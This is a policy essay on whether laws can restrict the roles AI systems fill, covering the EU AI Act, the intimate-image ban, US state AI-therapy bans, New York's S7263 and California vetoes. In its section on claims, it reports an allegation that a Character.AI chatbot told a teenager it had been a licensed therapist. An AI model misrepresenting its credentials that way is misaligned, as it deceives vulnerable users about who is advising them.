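# Can the law limit the roles that advanced AI systems take on?

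## What a legal restriction on an AI role consists of

A role restriction is a legally binding rule that forbids artificial intelligence (AI) from filling some function in society, or sets conditions for filling it. A role is whatever the system does for or to people, such as diagnosing, hiring, driving, judging or choosing targets. States have long restricted such roles for people, mostly through licences and professional duties. Extending this practice to machines became harder once companies began to sell general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks but were not built for any particular one.

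In one hour, the same general chatbot might draft a contract for the sale of a used car, comfort a user with depression, and rank forty applicants for a warehouse job. The company that runs it may not know that any of these conversations took place. Whether the law can stop each use depends on who is using the chatbot, which country they are in, and what its maker has said it is for.

### The terms

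Most of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the *provider* as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, and the *deployer* as whoever uses the system in their own work, which excludes private use. The employer who ranks applicants is therefore a deployer, but the user with depression is not, so in that user's conversation the Act could place a duty only on the provider.

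The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Many of the Act's duties depend on it. This works well enough for software that reads X-rays, but it is awkward for a chatbot because the provider can truthfully say that the product has no particular purpose.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule because it fixes in advance what is forbidden. "Drive with due care" is a standard, which leaves the judgement to a court or regulator. Statutes often mix the two, even in prohibitions that look absolute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems whose purpose is to generate intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible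 result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a standard that a court or regulator will have to interpret later.

### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of these bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on intimate images, since 2 December 2026. High-risk uses stay legal but carry heavy duties. They include AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, and the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting CVs and scoring people for credit. The duties begin in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Transparency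 duties took effect in August 2026 and require, among other things, that chatbots tell people they are dealing with AI. Most remaining uses fall into a minimal-risk class. General-purpose models have their own chapter, which the Parliament and the member states added during the negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, this chapter regulates models by capability, while the rest of the Act regulates by risk.

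The Act does not ban outright anything the chatbot does in its busy hour. For the car contract and the comforting conversation, it requires little more than a notice that the user is talking to a machine, unless the provider markets the chatbot as a medical device or the system exploits the user's vulnerability in a harmful way. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply, because it covers only workplaces and schools, and only systems that use biometric data such as faces or voices, not typed sentences. Ranking applicants falls under Annex III, but the employer may continue doing it, subject to conditions from December 2027.

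### Four types of restriction

A *ban* forbids AI from filling a role at all. The EU, for example, bans emotion recognition at work, so an employer there may not use a camera system to infer whether staff are bored, however accurate the system is.

*Prior approval* lets a system fill a role only after an authority, or a body acting under its supervision, has permitted it. EU product law already requires some products to pass a conformity assessment, in which an outside body tests or inspects them before sale. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI counts as high-risk when it is such a product or a safety component of one. The Commission has in mind systems such as AI for robot-assisted surgery.

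Under a *human decision requirement*, a person must make, review or be able to overturn a decision that AI prepares. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it will apply to recruitment software. According to the legal news site Mondaq's summary of the draft guidelines, putting a recruiter at the end of the process does not take the software out of the high-risk class, because it does not change the system's purpose, which determines the class.

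*Liability* is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. A woman had settled a disability claim with the insurer, tried to reopen it, and then filed a second lawsuit. By the Daily Journal's account, she used ChatGPT to prepare 44 motions and other requests in that second case, and the filings cited a precedent that, according to the complaint, does not exist. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and an injunction against OpenAI giving legal assistance in Illinois. The injunction would amount to a court-imposed ban in that state.

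The types of restriction take effect at different times. Bans and approval requirements apply before anyone encounters the system, while a requirement that a human make the decision applies during use. Liability applies after an injury, although the prospect of paying damages may change a provider's conduct earlier.

### The argument that such rules cannot work

Sceptics reason roughly as follows.

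1. A general-purpose system can fill thousands of roles, and users invent new ones all the time. No legislature can list them.
2. Legislators must therefore fall back on general wording, and general wording is vague.
3. Companies evade vague rules, or else fear them so much that they withdraw harmless uses as well.
4. So legal rules do not constrain the roles that AI takes on.

An early and much-quoted source for this doubt is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a seventeen-member panel for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel agreed that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly between domains. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an essay in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, endorsed the finding and warned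 against "too broad a brush".

I think sceptics get less from the panel than they often suppose.

The 2016 panel objected to regulating AI as a whole but said that various industries would need their own regulations, which are close to role restrictions. The technology was also different then. The panel found no "general purpose" AI, and each application took years of specialised work, so a regulator could attach a rule for medical software to a medical product.

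That convenience is gone with newer systems, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) raises the same doubt about them. One model can help to screen tenants, write children's stories and debug code. These uses have no danger in common, only technical properties such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Rules that target the model must rest on those properties, so they are broad in scope but shallow in substance. Wang and colleagues propose regulating uses and consequences instead, and reserving technical thresholds for severe risks that other rules cannot practically address.

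If they are right, the first premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. A legislature that wants to restrict AI in hiring only needs to define hiring, without listing the thousands of other things a chatbot can do. The difficulty is then in deciding which borderline cases the definition covers.

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the 2016 panel offered some evidence against it. The panel cited a comparison of privacy regulation in four European countries and the United States by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who also sat on the committee that oversaw the Stanford study. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules had led companies to treat privacy as a matter of avoiding fines. American and German law set vaguer goals but made companies disclose a good deal and punished those that fell short, and companies there put more effort into protecting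 privacy. The comparison covers only five countries and one field of law, so it cannot settle the question for AI, but it suggests that loosely worded rules can still work where enforcement is serious.

### The argument for binding rules

The defenders' case also has premises that one can accept or reject separately.

1. The law already governs many roles whoever fills them, so restricting AI in those roles extends a familiar practice.
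2. A company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.
3. Money paid afterwards cannot make good some harms, such as a death.
4. So where a role can do harm of that kind, the law should bind companies before the harm occurs.

The first premise is well supported. Driving, surgery and legal practice all require a licence or certificate, as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence pointed out, and American agencies were already overseeing medical devices, drones and automated trading in 2016. OpenAI's usage policy illustrates the second premise. The passage quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* rules out legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", but OpenAI wrote that condition and is free to delete it. Wang and colleagues support the third premise, accepting that remedies after the event may be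 inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage. The user with depression faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because damages can't reverse the result if the conversation goes badly enough.

The second and third premises are reasons to want binding rules. Only the first bears on whether such rules would work, and it rests almost entirely on experience with humans. Because a chatbot has no career to lose, as a lawyer does, the penalty for breaking professional rules has to fall on a company. The Stanford panel also could not say who would have to pass the bar examination when software gives the advice.

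### What has to hold for a restriction to work

A legal restriction on an AI role changes what companies and users do only if five conditions are all met.

A role can be restricted only if somebody can recognise it, and even specialists disagree about general-purpose systems. Before the European Commission published its draft guidelines, the law firm Ropes & Gray told clients that general workplace AI tools used in connection with hiring decisions are generally not high-risk. Under the draft, by contrast, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. The draft is non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. New York legislators have proposed a narrower restriction,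 a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Posing as a professional is easier to recognise than giving professional advice, but a chatbot that never claims to be a lawyer could presumably still draft motions.

A restriction must also make someone responsible. Under the AI Act, a deployer who turns an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations, so an employer who ranks applicants with a chatbot may inherit them if the provider has clearly excluded that use. Where no such provision applies, each party can blame the other. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to end the Illinois case, arguing that the complaint belongs with the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The argument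 has some force in general. Courts mostly limit liability to foreseeable harm, and Wang and colleagues note that telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. But they add that AI providers keep control over the systems they release and should not escape responsibility altogether.

Authorities or injured people must then find out about breaches, which is hard when the role consists of a private conversation. The sanction must also outweigh the gain from breaking the rule, even after accounting for the chance of never getting caught. The AI Act's maximum fines are large. A guide on Mondaq lists them as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties.

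Finally, the rule must take effect, and it must reach the system. The EU's high-risk duties for recruitment software were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal nine days earlier, postponed them to December 2027. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. The AI Act can bind foreign companies that sell into the EU, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the provider's involvement, so the model may stay in use after the provider has withdrawn it.

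From here on, a restriction is called *effective* if it measurably changes which AI systems companies deploy or what people use them for. Passing a law is not enough, and neither is fining a company that then carries on as before. Evidence of an effect could be a product withdrawn from a market, a function that the provider has blocked, or an employer who has stopped using a tool, compared as far as possible with what would have happened without the law. If users simply move to another system that fills the same role, the law has changed one company's product without limiting the role. An effective rule is not always a good one, since a provider that blocks harmless conversations about sadness out of caution has also changed what it deploys. The EU's conditions on ranking job applicants have been law since 2024 but do not yet bind companies, so any effect so far comes from companies preparing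 early.

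## Writing a role into law: vague wording and the range of uses

A legislature that wants to keep AI out of a role has to describe the role in words that a court can apply. The sceptics predict that it will produce either an endless list of uses or a phrase so general that nobody knows what it covers. Enough laws and bills now exist to test that prediction against their wording. Therapy provides the most material, since National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* describes laws in eight American states besides California, and their wording differs markedly.

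### Describing the machine or describing the job

Wang and colleagues call rules aimed at a general-purpose model broad but shallow, and they base part of their case on definitions legislators have already written. New Mexico's HB 60 defines AI to include systems that generate content, but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. The maker of a credit-scoring model with thirty inputs could comply, but the maker of a chatbot trained on billions of sentences has no such list to disclose. A threshold based on computing power misses a misinformation bot that needs little computing power, and it can cover a large climate model that poses no threat.

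Technical definitions also make laws easier to evade. According to Wang and colleagues, the EU's law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, exposing plants to chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops can have the same commercial traits and may carry comparable or greater risks, but the law's definition doesn't cover them.

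In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), written before chatbots were widespread, Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley similarly argued that no legal definition of a robot or of AI stays accurate for long. Some definitions are too broad. California's law on social media bots, as they read it, could classify a person with a smartphone as a bot. Others are too narrow, like the American vehicle safety standards that assumed a human driver. Casey and Lemley advised legislators to regulate behaviour rather than things. Where a law needs a definition, they recommended that regulators write it and keep it short-lived.

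New York's legislature recently passed a bill that would have required every generative AI platform, whatever its use, to display a notice that its output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026, according to WSKG's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", which would have covered artistic work that nobody takes as fact. The bill closely fits Wang and colleagues' description. It was broad because it applied to every system, and shallow because it required only a notice that ChatGPT already shows.

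The sceptics have a good case about laws that regulate AI as such. But a role restriction starts from a verb, such as diagnose, hire or treat, and legislators have found several ways to specify what the verb covers.

### Four ways to describe a role

The AI Act mostly describes roles by intended purpose. Outside regulated products, Article 6 makes a system high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, whose eight areas include education, employment and law enforcement. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A company that sells CV-ranking software can tell from that entry whether its product is covered.

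The vague wording is in the exemptions. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for an assessment. Software that files applications by job title clearly qualifies. A tool that summarises each application for the recruiter is harder to place, since a summary that leaves out a candidate's best job may determine the outcome. The Act reduces this uncertainty by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as most tools that score applicants do.

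For chatbots with no stated purpose, the Act relies on Article 25, which can pass a provider's obligations to a deployer. Read literally, it could require a warehouse manager who gives forty CVs to a chatbot to provide technical documentation for a model whose training the manager knows nothing about. Wang and colleagues add that such a rule needs clear boundaries between the companies involved, which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a particular job) blurs. American product law usually does not hold the supplier of a sound component liable, but nobody can separate a fine-tuned model into a component and a finished product.

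Illinois's 2025 therapy law defines the role by its function, whatever the product is called. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or *improve* a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover a meditation app, even though the app does not diagnose or treat anyone. But the law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy, so the app is probably exempt if it does not converse with users. California's bill SB 903 left out "improve". In June 2026 its definition covered services to "diagnose, or treat", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026).

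A legislature can also describe functions in much finer detail, at least for professionals. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI to detect a patient's emotions, even if the therapist reviews the result. A therapist would therefore break the law by using a transcription tool that flagged rising distress in a patient's voice. Colorado lets AI draft recommendations and treatment plans that the clinician then approves. National Law Review places Nevada at the strict end, because its law generally confines therapists to administrative uses. All three states' rules are specific, but they differ on how much of a therapist's work AI should do.

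Colorado's HB 26-1195 regulates what a company claims about its chatbot. The company may offer a mental health chatbot but may not represent it as a therapist. Tennessee has the same prohibition and, according to National Law Review, little else. Regulators can check compliance with such a rule by reading an app store page. California's AB 489, in force since the start of 2026, covers the system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so it also applies to a chatbot that claims a licence during a conversation. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024, has alleged that a Character.AI chatbot told him it had been a licensed therapist since 1999.

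Rules about claims become uncertain when the claim and the disclaimer appear on the same screen. The Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that answers sad messages with reassurance and advice, above smaller type that reads "Treat everything it says as fiction." A court could find either the name or the small print decisive. The company could also rename the character "Good Listener" and leave the advice unchanged, so such rules protect users from a false belief about who is advising them but do little about the quality of the advice.

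New York's Senate Bill S7263 borrows its definitions from existing licensing laws. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) quotes the clause, which bars a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that those laws would forbid an unlicensed person to give. That one clause covers medicine, dentistry, nursing, pharmacy, engineering, architecture, social work, law and several other professions, as the libertarian magazine Reason noted in *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026). The state listed these professional roles long ago, and its courts have had decades to define their limits, which is the most direct reply to the claim that no legislature can list AI's possible roles.

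The official title of S7263 is about chatbots "impersonating" professionals, and most summaries repeat that, but the operative clause is much broader. An operator could be liable if its chatbot drafted a motion, even if the chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer. According to Mondaq's *New York Moves To Curb "AI Impersonation" Of Licensed Professionals*, a notice that the user is talking to a machine would not help the operator. The clause's limits depend almost entirely on the word "substantive", and most of what people ask falls between the clearer cases. "Tenants have a right to heating in winter" is presumably general information, while "Withhold your March rent and send the landlord this letter" is presumably legal advice.

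Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* argues that courts would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that nobody would demand that libraries remove books on law or mental health. A library book, unlike a chatbot, cannot apply the law to the reader's own lease, which weakens the comparison. But the comparison still has some force because S7263 covers "information" as well as advice.

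A Senate committee approved S7263 unanimously in late February 2026, and the bill reached its third reading on 4 March but then stalled. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June without having passed the Senate. Virginia's HB 669, whose original version also covered many professions and let users sue, did not advance beyond committee.

### One conversation, three products

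Suppose a woman tells an AI system that she has not slept properly for weeks and sees no point in getting up. The system asks how long she has felt like this, tells her that it sounds like depression, takes her through an exercise for questioning negative thoughts, and suggests that she see a doctor. Suppose also that three products would have exactly this conversation with her: a general chatbot, a wellness app sold for "calm and better sleep", and a subscription service sold as an "AI therapist". The answers below are based on the wording of each text, not on court rulings, and the New York column shows what the bill would have done.

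| Product | Illinois (function) | Tennessee (claim) | New York S7263 (licensed profession) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Unclear: the company does not sell therapy, but the exercise may "improve" mental health | Allowed, unless the company presents it as a therapist | Operator liable if the reply was "substantive", a person would have needed a licence to give it, and the user came to harm |
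| Wellness app | Unclear, with more risk: the company sells better mood | Allowed on the same condition | Same test |
| Service sold as an "AI therapist" | Prohibited | Prohibited | Same test |

Under Tennessee's law, the answer depends entirely on how the product is labeled. A company can move from the bottom row to the middle one by rewriting its sales page, and the woman would notice no difference. The EU's intended-purpose method shares much of this weakness because it relies so heavily on the provider's own description of the product. Under the New York bill, the answer depends on the conversation instead of the label, which seems fairer, but no operator could know the answer in advance. Under Illinois's law, the answer is clear for the product that is advertised as therapy and uncertain for the rest.

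The firm answer has some value, because Illinois and Tennessee can both deal with products advertised or offered as AI therapists without fine judgement. The sponsors of SB 903 named five such products, including TherapistGPT and "Abby-Your AI Therapist". But the sceptics can fairly point to the top row, the borderline case, which may also be the most common one for this role. The Los Angeles Times reports that, by some estimates, one in eight teenagers and young adults uses chatbots for mental health advice, and much of that use presumably involves general chatbots that nobody markets as therapy.

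### Banning an output whatever the system is for

The newest drafting method starts from what the system produces. Article 5(1a), which Jarovsky quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), sets out a four-step test for when a provider breaks the AI Act's new ban on intimate images made without consent.

1. The material must be realistic and must show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. An edit that exposes no more than the original photograph did falls outside. (A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.)
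2. If producing such material is the system's intended purpose, the provider may not put it on the market. For an app that a company sells for "undressing" photographs, the inquiry ends here.
3. If the system has some other purpose, it matters whether the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that a user can get without significant technical modification.
4. If so, the provider is in breach unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output, and that correct misuse which people observe or report.

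Deployers face a simpler test. They break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The preamble treats accidental generation as outside the ban, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

This largely answers the argument from the range of uses. The legislators named one forbidden result, and a provider cannot avoid the prohibition just by truthfully saying that its product has no particular purpose. That defence protects a general chatbot from many purpose-based rules, but under Article 5(1a) it only moves the provider from the second step to the third.

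The vague words are now "adequate" and "reliably". If a service makes a million images a day and its filters miss one forbidden image in every ten thousand produced, a hundred get through each day. The article does not settle whether such filters are adequate. The preamble refers to measures that reflect the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce the likelihood" of the output, but "sufficiently" is also vague. The preamble does give examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. William Fry infers that a provider that relied on its contract terms alone would struggle to show that its measures were adequate. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025 and do not cover the new ban.

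Even so, the move helps, because testers can measure how often the filters fail by running the system, while honest experts may never agree on what counts as therapy. A regulator must still choose an acceptable failure rate, but it can use test results to do so and to compare a provider with its competitors. Because the duty refers to the state of the art, it should also tighten as safeguards improve, without any amendment. This assessment rests on the text alone, since the ban has applied for only a few days.

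A picture does not show whether the person in it consented, so a cautious provider will probably block all realistic nudity of identifiable people, including images that the law allows. It is also unclear whether a test based on outputs would work for other roles. Software can recognise a sexual image with reasonable confidence from the image alone, but a conversation becomes therapy gradually, over many messages, none of which need be objectionable. An output test suits therapy only if a legislature specifies particular harmful replies, such as encouragement to self-harm. California attempted something close to this in 2025.

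### Two Californian vetoes

AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots from being offered to minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, PYMNTS reported. It would have applied to systems that simulate a humanlike relationship by retaining personal information and asking unprompted emotional questions. The penalty would have been $25,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products, according to AP's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids’ access to AI chatbots* (2025).

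The phrase "foreseeably capable" explains much of the objection. Like Article 5(1a), it relies on foreseeability, but the fourth step of the EU's test exempts providers with good safeguards, while "capable" on its face allows no such exemption. With enough prompting, a user can get a language model to produce almost any kind of text, so even a careful company could hardly promise that its chatbot was incapable of a bad reply. It could only bar minors from using the chatbot. Technology companies warned that children would lose AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia.

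The bill's supporters did not accept that reading. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a statement from Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, describes the bill as requiring chatbots to meet fundamental safety standards before companies offer them to minors. Both the group and the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, attributed the veto to industry pressure. AP cites an advocacy group's estimate that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against this bill and a milder one. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that nobody outside the governor's office knew what redrafting would satisfy him, which is consistent with the supporters' suspicion.

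The lobbying and the drafting fault could both have played a part, and what happened next suggests that the wording mattered. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks and, in certain cases, to notify parents when a child threatens self-harm. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The new law requires companies to take particular steps, whereas AB 1064 set out what their products must be incapable of doing. SB 1119 is much easier to comply with, but it also restricts the role less, since a fifteen-year-old can still use a companion chatbot.

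Legislators revised SB 903, the therapy bill, more than most bills. An early version followed Illinois and prohibited anyone from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducted it, according to the official digests on CalMatters' *SB 903* page. Later versions prohibited companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots, and limited what clinics and therapists could delegate to AI.

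In July 2026 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found two loopholes in the bill. It had defined "use of artificial intelligence" as administrative and supplementary support, and then regulated that use. Under a strict reading, a clinic that handed therapy over entirely to a machine was not "using" AI and faced no restriction, even though the bill's author meant to prevent this. The bill also had a narrow exemption for chatbots that federal regulators had approved for talking to patients, followed by a general exemption for any AI tool they had approved, which made the narrow one redundant. The author agreed to close both loopholes.

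The repaired bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he found its definitions and scope so broad that they would harm clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. He objected in particular that a clinician would have to approve routine screening decisions directly. For example, a professional would have had to approve each result of an online questionnaire that sends one person to an appointment tomorrow and another to one next month. TechNet, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Meta, called this a "clinician bottleneck" in a state where every county is short of behavioural health workers.

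The sponsors, among them the psychologists' and family therapists' associations, replied that the bill did not prohibit AI in mental health care and only kept a human in charge of it. The hospital and medical associations objected on different grounds, saying that existing licensing law already forbids psychotherapy by AI and that this part of the bill was therefore redundant. If they are right, the bill's main new effect would have been on clinics. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, has said that he will reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December 2026.

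In the screening dispute, the governor objected because the bill clearly covered something he wanted to allow. Vagueness had little to do with it, since the list of acts that needed approval was fairly precise and everybody understood that it included screening. Sceptics tend to confuse vagueness with overbreadth, but a vague rule needs more detail, whereas legislators often narrow an overbroad one by returning to a looser phrase.

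### Rules, standards and later correction

Newsom in effect gave clinics more freedom and less certainty when he vetoed SB 903 and signed AB 1979 on the same day. AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also prohibits them from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Under SB 903, a clinic would have known that a professional had to approve each screening result, whereas under AB 1979 it has to estimate what the Medical Board will later think reasonable.

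Lawmakers can define a role with a precise rule or a looser standard. A rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should, because its author has to fix the boundary before seeing the cases. Wang and colleagues observe that the complaint about technical thresholds is really a complaint about rules, and that technical requirements could equally be written as standards, such as a duty to filter outputs for fairness. A standard fits the individual case better, but it leads to disputes and makes companies cautious because they cannot predict the result. Both problems are greater with general-purpose systems, since a badly drawn rule affects very many uses and a loose standard leaves very many people unsure what the law requires.

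Legislators can enact a standard and let somebody else add the rules. For example, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable way as far as technically feasible, with no exception for short texts. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, exempts text below 200 tokens (very roughly 150 English words) from watermarking. William Fry reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Providers that don't follow it must prove compliance some other way and may receive more requests for information. A similar document giving acceptable failure rates for image filters would remove much of the uncertainty in Article 5(1a).

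Guidance of this kind is quick to revise, but it cannot bind a court. A list in the law is binding, and Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to one such list, Annex III, without new legislation. It does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. This is close to Casey and Lemley's recommendation that a regulator keep the definition current. However, a new use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Psychotherapy is not an area of its own, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could add therapy chatbots by itself. The Commission also cannot extend the list of bans by delegated act, which is why the prohibition on sexual imagery had to come through the Digital Omnibus.

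## What bans have done in practice

After a ban takes effect, suppliers may withdraw, users may stop, or the activity may move somewhere the ban does not apply. All three are beginning to happen under the American bans on AI therapy. There is a longer record for Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT and for the bans on police facial recognition that American cities have passed since 2019.

### AI therapy in Illinois

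Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois ban on 1 August 2025, and it took effect immediately. Within about a week, Ash, an app advertised as the "first AI designed for therapy", had stopped letting people in Illinois set up a profile. According to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, the company explained in a pop-up that the state was still working out its policies and that "we've decided not to operate in Illinois." This explanation and the timing leave little doubt that the company left because of the law, before any regulator could have fined it.

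Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, stayed available in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, found much of the state's law "very muddy" (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). The company had adopted the word "therapist" after users put it in their reviews, because it helped the app show up in searches. In late September 2025 it dropped therapy and medical terms again, and changed "empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care". The makers of other apps told Shastri they would change nothing until the law was clearer.

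ChatGPT and other general chatbots also remained available in Illinois. Popular Science pointed out in *Illinois' ban on AI therapy won't stop people from asking chatbots* that the law does not penalise people who ask a general chatbot for help. By October 2025, Ash's makers were using their message to Illinois users to ask them to email their legislators, and to object that the state had banned Ash while leaving "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm.

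General chatbots probably provide most AI mental health support. In WUSF's *Your new therapist* (2026), Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, recalled OpenAI engineers telling him that 5% to 10% of roughly 800 million ChatGPT users relied on it for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people worldwide. The founder of OhSofia, one of some 45 AI therapy apps that reporters found in Apple's store in March 2026, put its downloads in the six figures. The comparison is rough because Insel's figure is second-hand and downloads are not the same as users. Even so, a state that removed every specialised app would probably leave most AI mental health support in place.

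Enforcement in Illinois depends on complaints. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates them, and its secretary, Mario Treto Jr., declined to say which scenarios would break the law, according to eWeek's *Illinois Outlaws AI Mental Health Therapy*. The department can impose a fine only after an administrative hearing, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. Users who like a chatbot have little reason to report it, so most complaints will presumably come from people a chatbot has hurt or from the professions it competes with.

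The maximum fine in Illinois is $10,000 per offence, compared with $15,000 in Nevada. In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, the law professor doubted that $10,000 would deter companies, though she saw the departure of some apps as a sign that the law was working. One therapy app charges $690 a year, so a single maximum fine would equal the annual fees of about fifteen subscribers. The total would become a serious expense if the state treated every user as a separate offence.

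As of early December 2026, no state appears to have announced a penalty under a therapy ban. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), Holland & Knight's survey of enforcement, leads with cases from 2026, but none of them arose from a therapy ban. They are settlements with bereaved and injured families and a complaint by Pennsylvania's medical board.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after study either. The existing surveys cover the whole country. In March 2026 KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that one in six American adults, and 28% of those aged 18 to 29, had used AI for advice or information about their mental health in the previous year, according to KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Those figures show that AI is widely used in this role nationally, but a fall in Illinois alone would hardly change them. To detect one, researchers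 would have to ask the same questions in Illinois and in similar states without a ban, before and after August 2025. They would also have to record which product each person used, because a move from Ash to ChatGPT could otherwise look like no change.

Such a study could now cover more states. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont besides Illinois and Nevada. Including Tennessee is generous, since its law mainly restricts how a company may present its chatbot. It is too early to learn much from the newer laws. Colorado's took effect only on 12 August 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders*.

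### People who have no therapist

Opponents of the bans worry most about people who would otherwise get no help. Insel, citing his former agency's research, told WUSF that most people who need mental health care do not receive it, and that only 40% of those who receive it get "minimally acceptable care". Talk therapy can cost hundreds of dollars an hour without insurance. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health.

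There is also some evidence that a carefully built chatbot can help. A Dartmouth College team ran the first known randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot, Therabot, for mental health treatment in people diagnosed with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After eight weeks, people who used Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who had not. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, objected that Illinois had no clear pathway for developers to show that an app was safe and effective. Without one, a ban applies equally to tested and untested apps.

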